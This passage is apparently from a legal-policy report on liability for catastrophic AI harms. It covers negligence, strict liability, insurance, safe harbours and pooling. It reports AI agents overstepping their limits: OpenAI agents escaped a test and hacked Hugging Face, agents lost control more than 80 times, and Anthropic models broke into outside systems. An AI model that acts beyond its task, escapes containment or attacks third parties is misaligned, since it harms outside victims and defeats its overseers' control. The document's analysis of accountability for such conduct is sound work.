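B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $10 billion. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million, and the developer can reasonably leave the safeguard out. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 million, and leaving it out is negligent. The expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard at 1 in 500. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can easily differ by a factor of 100, so two honest experts could lead a court to opposite conclusions.

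A court could also take a weighted average of the estimates. If it gives the 1-in-100 estimate a 20% chance of being right and the 1-in-10,000 estimate an 80% chance, the average is about 1 in 480, just enough to require the safeguard. But the victim has to prove negligence, so a court that can't tell which expert is right may find that the victim hasn't proved it.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. They usually hear an instruction about reasonable care and listen to experts argue about the risk, but the disagreement over P remains.

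### What a court may infer from a threshold

A developer's own threshold can help a victim show that the harm was foreseeable. A company that has published a policy about models that help novices make biological weapons can hardly claim that it never considered the possibility. But capability thresholds seldom state the probability of harm (P).

The same limitation applies to executives' public warnings. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders rather than damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The estimate is good evidence that Anthropic knew of serious danger. But it covers every way AI could go wrong, while the Hand formula requires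 the probability of a particular harm that a particular precaution would have prevented.

US courts will often let a jury hear that a developer broke its own rule, but they generally won't treat the breach as proof of negligence. If they did, companies with strict policies would face more liability than companies with vague ones. The breach is most damaging to the developer's case when the policy explains why the rule was necessary and the harm is the one the rule was meant to prevent.

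Following industry custom isn't a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The paper concludes that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, since a court can use them to decide what counts as reasonable practice.

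### Proving fault after the Hugging Face attack

An employer normally has to pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. OpenAI would therefore have been liable if one of its staff had carried out the attack to get a better test score. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule doesn't cover AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons. The main federal anti-hacking law doesn't fit well either, because it requires intent, so Hugging Face would probably have to show that people at OpenAI were negligent.

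The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, sets out most of what a negligence claim would need. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards, broke its own policies and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

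OpenAI can reply that it had a reason to remove the safeguards, since a model that refuses to attack anything can't show testers how well it attacks. Weil isn't sure that removing them was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the benefits of the test. He also notes that OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and isolated the test environment. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a company spokesperson's statement that the lawsuit concerns a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may help show that the problem is hard, but the tugboat case suggests that a common failing can still be negligent.

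The intruders reached limited data and some credentials, so Hugging Face's own losses were probably modest. But the Hand formula includes all foreseeable harm, not just the harm that occurred, so even a case about a minor break-in can depend on the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Suppose live monitoring of the test would have cost $2 million and, without it, there was a 10% chance of an escape. If a typical escape costs $5 million but 1 in 100 costs $5 billion, the expected loss is about $5.5 million, and OpenAI should have paid for the monitoring. If only 1 in 1,000 costs $5 billion, the expected loss is about $1 million, and OpenAI could reasonably have gone without it.

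Some legal rules would make fault easier to prove. According to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), California's AB 316 bars a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. This removes one defence but doesn't establish that the company was careless. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan would go further by letting a jury infer carelessness from AI behaviour that closely resembles a serious crime, without more evidence about the developer's precautions. Similarly, the law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software.

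Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn investigators against concentrating on the models' behaviour instead of management's decisions, because this could help the company defend itself. The warning makes sense for a negligence case, where describing a model as uncontrollable makes managers look less careless, but in a strict liability case the same description would help the victim.

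Future victims should find it easier to prove foreseeability. The law professor Ryan Calo says in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (The Straits Times) that this "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Hugging Face says it isn't pursuing legal action for now, and the existing lawsuits wouldn't compensate it. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wants a court to forbid further unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents, and seeks no damages. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit". California wants the court to order changes and impose penalties. Its suit could still help later victims by forcing OpenAI to disclose internal evidence, though Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, caution that disclosure depends on the case not settling before trial.

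### Defective products

Victims can also claim that a product was defective. In the United States, they would usually argue that the developer chose an unsafe design or gave inadequate warnings. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, product liability doesn't help Hugging Face because it never bought or relied on OpenAI's model. This seems too strong, because California has let injured bystanders sue over defective products since 1969. A bigger obstacle is that the attack came from an internal test, and one of the models involved was not yet on sale.

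The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When a claim is technically very complex, a court can presume a defect, or a link between defect and harm, that the victim has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though EU countries may restrict this defence. A developer would have to show that the defect itself was undiscoverable, not just that nobody could calculate how often it would cause harm.

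The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't compensate Hugging Face or the firms in the invented $60 million ransomware attack. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

US courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives, because rock can hit a neighbour's house even when the crew does everything right. Weil thinks developing frontier AI belongs in the same category, and so does Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

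Courts commonly weigh six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, and not all six have to be present. Two facts from 2026 are especially relevant. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to Mondaq, Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 test sessions, although the agents had internet access by design and no containment had failed.

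| Factor | For strict liability in the Hugging Face case | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | More than 80 losses of control | Many may have harmed nobody |
| Harm likely to be great | Similar agents could reach hospitals or power grids | The intruders took limited data and credentials |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Agents exceeded their tasks even without a containment failure | OpenAI's public safeguards would probably have stopped the attack |
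| Activity isn't common | Few companies test frontier models for hacking | Ordinary businesses now use AI agents |
| Unsuitable location | The agents could reach the public internet | An isolated test environment is where such tests belong |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Outsiders bore the risk without agreeing to it | Tests find dangers before release |

The third factor is a problem for plaintiffs. The more evidence California produces that OpenAI ignored obvious precautions, the more the attack looks like the result of ordinary negligence, which reasonable care would have prevented. Weil's argument is stronger if OpenAI took reasonable precautions and they failed anyway. Porcaro acknowledges another problem, that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to physical injury and property damage, not stolen data.

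Strict liability has a major advantage when risk models are unvalidated, because the court doesn't need to decide how likely the harm was. A developer that skips the $20 million safeguard because it believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 has to pay for the catastrophe if it happens. Publishing a low estimate doesn't help the developer in court, so it has a reason to make its private estimate as accurate as possible. It also has a reason to look for precautions that no judge would have thought to require.

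The main objection to strict liability is that it also makes useful activities more expensive. A developer might run fewer realistic hacking tests if it had to pay for every accident, and would then learn less about its models before release. Legislators could reduce this effect by applying the same rule to harm after release, so that skipping the tests wouldn't avoid liability.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York take a narrower approach. As Weil describes them, they would apply when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. If neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or was careless about it, the developer would pay, however careful it had been.

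### Causation and shared blame

A victim also has to show that the developer's conduct caused the loss. In the invented cyber example, criminals carried out 200 successful attacks a year without the model and 480 when everyone had access to it. The model therefore accounted for 280 of the 480 attacks, or 58%. A victim with no other evidence could at least argue that the attack probably wouldn't have happened without the model.

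With the developer's safeguards, the model adds only 70 attacks to the original 200, so it accounts for 26% of the total. No victim could now use these figures to show that their attack probably wouldn't have happened without the model, and the developer might pay nothing for the $7 million a year in harm it adds. Victims could use conversation logs to find out which attackers used the model, but the developer usually holds them. A court could instead make the developer pay 26% of every victim's loss, which comes to $7 million. California's Supreme Court took a related approach in 1980, dividing liability by market share when women harmed by a drug couldn't identify which manufacturer had made it.

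The developer can also argue that the criminals' decision to attack, rather than its own release, was the legal cause of the harm. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and the developer may have described the crime in detail in its own risk model. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to provide adequate security.

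Several parties may share liability for the same harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts divide liability between a user and an AI provider according to who had control, what the user authorised, who relied on whom, what was foreseeable, and how far the system departed from its task. A user who tells an agent to get a competitor's files "by any means" should bear more of the loss than one who asked for a market report. Lior considers frontier developers best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy a model if their choices contributed to the harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially changed the product, or if it intentionally misused the product contrary to the warranty terms and that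 misuse caused the harm.

Evaluators can be at fault too. In the break-ins by Anthropic's models, an outside evaluation partner had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. The models got in partly through weak passwords, so the victims' own poor security might also reduce the damages they could recover.

Suppose such a break-in causes $10 million in losses, and a court assigns 40% of the blame to the developer and 60% to an evaluator that has only $1 million. If each pays only its own share, the victims receive $4 million from the developer and $1 million from the evaluator. Under joint and several liability, they can also collect the evaluator's unpaid $5 million from the developer, which then pays $9 million in total. This protects the victims but also gives them a reason to sue the richest company involved, even if its share of the blame is small.

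### What compliance buys

A developer that followed its own thresholds can offer this as evidence of reasonable care. Complying with a safety law is usually also only evidence, because legislators often set just a minimum. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. But Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that the law doesn't let private citizens sue for violations. Legal Examiner explains that victims would still have to use existing negligence and product liability law.

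A safe harbour gives developers immunity from liability if they comply with set standards. Ball (2025) proposes one as part of a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join them. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims for harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its immunity, which gives careful companies a reason to avoid lenient bodies.

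Ball compares AI to other technologies on which the whole economy depends. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used electricity. He argues that intelligence has even more possible uses, so almost any misuse could count as foreseeable. He also doubts that randomly chosen judges and juries should write the first safety standards. He notes that victims receive only about half the money awarded in American tort cases, with lawyers and administrative costs taking most of the rest. In the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, victims receive about 85%.

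An important weakness in the comparison with electricity is that an AI developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and close accounts, while a power company can't tell which current runs a criminal's computer. Safe harbours depend on the quality of the standards developers must meet. If a private body accepts an unvalidated risk estimate, a developer could be immune from liability for a catastrophe that its auditor had judged too unlikely to matter.

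Ball suggests an alternative that partly answers this objection. Legislators could limit full protection to incidents below a certain number of deaths or, for example, $500 million in property damage. Above that level, a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the developer could lose protection. A developer would be immune for the $60 million attack but not necessarily for a $600 million one. The proposal never protects a developer whose model escapes from an internal test, so it wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack.

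Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would instead have protected developers from liability for the largest losses. It defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer wouldn't be liable if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a report on the model. Because this protection starts at $1 billion in property damage, a negligent developer whose model destroyed property on its own could owe the full amount for a $900 million loss but nothing for a $1.1 billion loss.

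The protocol would have to describe the developer's thresholds, but the bill sets no minimum for them. It requires only an "illustrative summary" of the actions the developer "may take" when a model reaches one. A company could therefore choose weak thresholds, follow them and gain immunity for a catastrophe.

OpenAI backed SB 3444 and described its support as part of an effort to build a consistent safety framework across states, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill that required independent audits. SB 3444 did not get out of committee before its deadline, and Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Both companies supported SB 315, which passed instead.

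### Losses too large to pay

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose an unsafe test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer has $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $50 million on a safeguard that would eliminate the risk.

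Weil wants courts to correct this with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. When risky conduct leads to a smaller accident, the court would add an amount based on the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused. In the example, the developer's expected payment is $90 million too low. If the test also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident, punitive damages of $9 billion for that accident would add the missing $90 million to the expected payment.

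This gives developers a reason to prevent disasters that no court could make them pay for afterwards. But $9 billion is 900 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional. The amount also depends on the unvalidated estimate of the chance of a trillion-dollar loss. If that chance is really 1 in 100,000, the right amount is $900 million. Weil accepts that the catastrophic risk in the Hugging Face case may have been small.

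He would also require developers to carry liability insurance from when they start using a model internally, or even earlier. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to question a developer's calculations and charge more for dangerous practices. But an insurer that sells $1 billion of cover has little reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion, and it has no record of past catastrophes to base its prices on.

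The amount of insurance available is still small. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing, quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Developers might therefore be unable to buy enough cover to comply with a law requiring full insurance.

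Many insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Specialist AI policies don't always fill the gap. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude systems that the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

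The richest developers could pay for a fairly large disaster without insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts Anthropic's funds on hand at about $131 billion, though the company also had roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power. Those funds would cover a loss of several billion dollars but not a severe pandemic.

### A pool like the nuclear industry's

American nuclear operators faced a similar shortage of insurance, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current rules, an operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

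The Act also channels claims to the operator's insurance and the common pool, even if a supplier made the faulty part. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. An AI version would spare victims most of the argument over whether the developer, evaluator or deployer was to blame. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this kind of scheme a "net" because it compensates people quickly without deciding who was at fault.

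Pooling liability also gives competitors a financial interest in each other's safety. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. AI developers that might have to pay for a rival's catastrophe would have a similar reason to demand access to that rival's tests.

But Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap limits what the industry pays, not the harm an accident can do. The cap also works as a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear the largest losses. The United States has more than 90 nuclear reactors to share the cost. If only six AI developers joined a $16 billion pool, each would have to contribute about $2.7 billion, and a weakness common to all their models could cause several claims at once. AI harms can also be harder to attribute than a reactor accident, which happens at a plant with a known operator.

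### Who pays for a $3 billion harm

Suppose a business gives an AI agent a legitimate task. The agent breaks into a supplier's network on its own initiative and destroys $3 billion of other companies' property. The business was not careless. The developer had rejected a $5 million safeguard that would have prevented the attack, because it estimated the chance of such an attack at 1 in 10,000. Insurance covers $300 million of the loss, and the developer has enough money to pay the rest.

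By the developer's estimate, the expected loss was $300,000, so the safeguard wasn't worth its cost. If the court decides the chance of harm was 1 in 100, the expected loss was $30 million, and the developer was negligent. The strict liability row assumes the court or legislature has extended the rule to AI. In the pool, the developer has $500 million of compulsory insurance instead, and it and five competitors each contribute up to $250 million, for a total of up to $2 billion.

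| Rule | Developer's insurer | Developer | Other developers | Victims or taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, risk of 1 in 10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $3 billion |
| Negligence, risk of 1 in 100 | $300 million | $2.7 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability | $300 million | $2.7 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Full safe harbour | $0 | $0 | $0 | $3 billion |
| Capped pool | $500 million | $250 million | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |

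SB 3444 would have produced the result in the safe harbour row if the developer had met the bill's conditions. Ball's safe harbour wouldn't have applied, because nobody misused the agent. If a criminal had directed the attack, Ball's full version would have protected the developer, but the developer could still have been sued under the version with a $500 million limit.

The pool may be better for the victims, even though it leaves $1 billion unpaid. If they have an even chance of proving negligence and keep half of any award after costs, they would receive $750 million on average from a lawsuit. They would receive about $1.7 billion from a pool as efficient as the vaccine scheme. But the developer would pay only $250 million of its own money instead of $2.7 billion. To give developers as strong a reason to prevent the attack, a pool would have to charge careless ones more or require safeguards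 directly.
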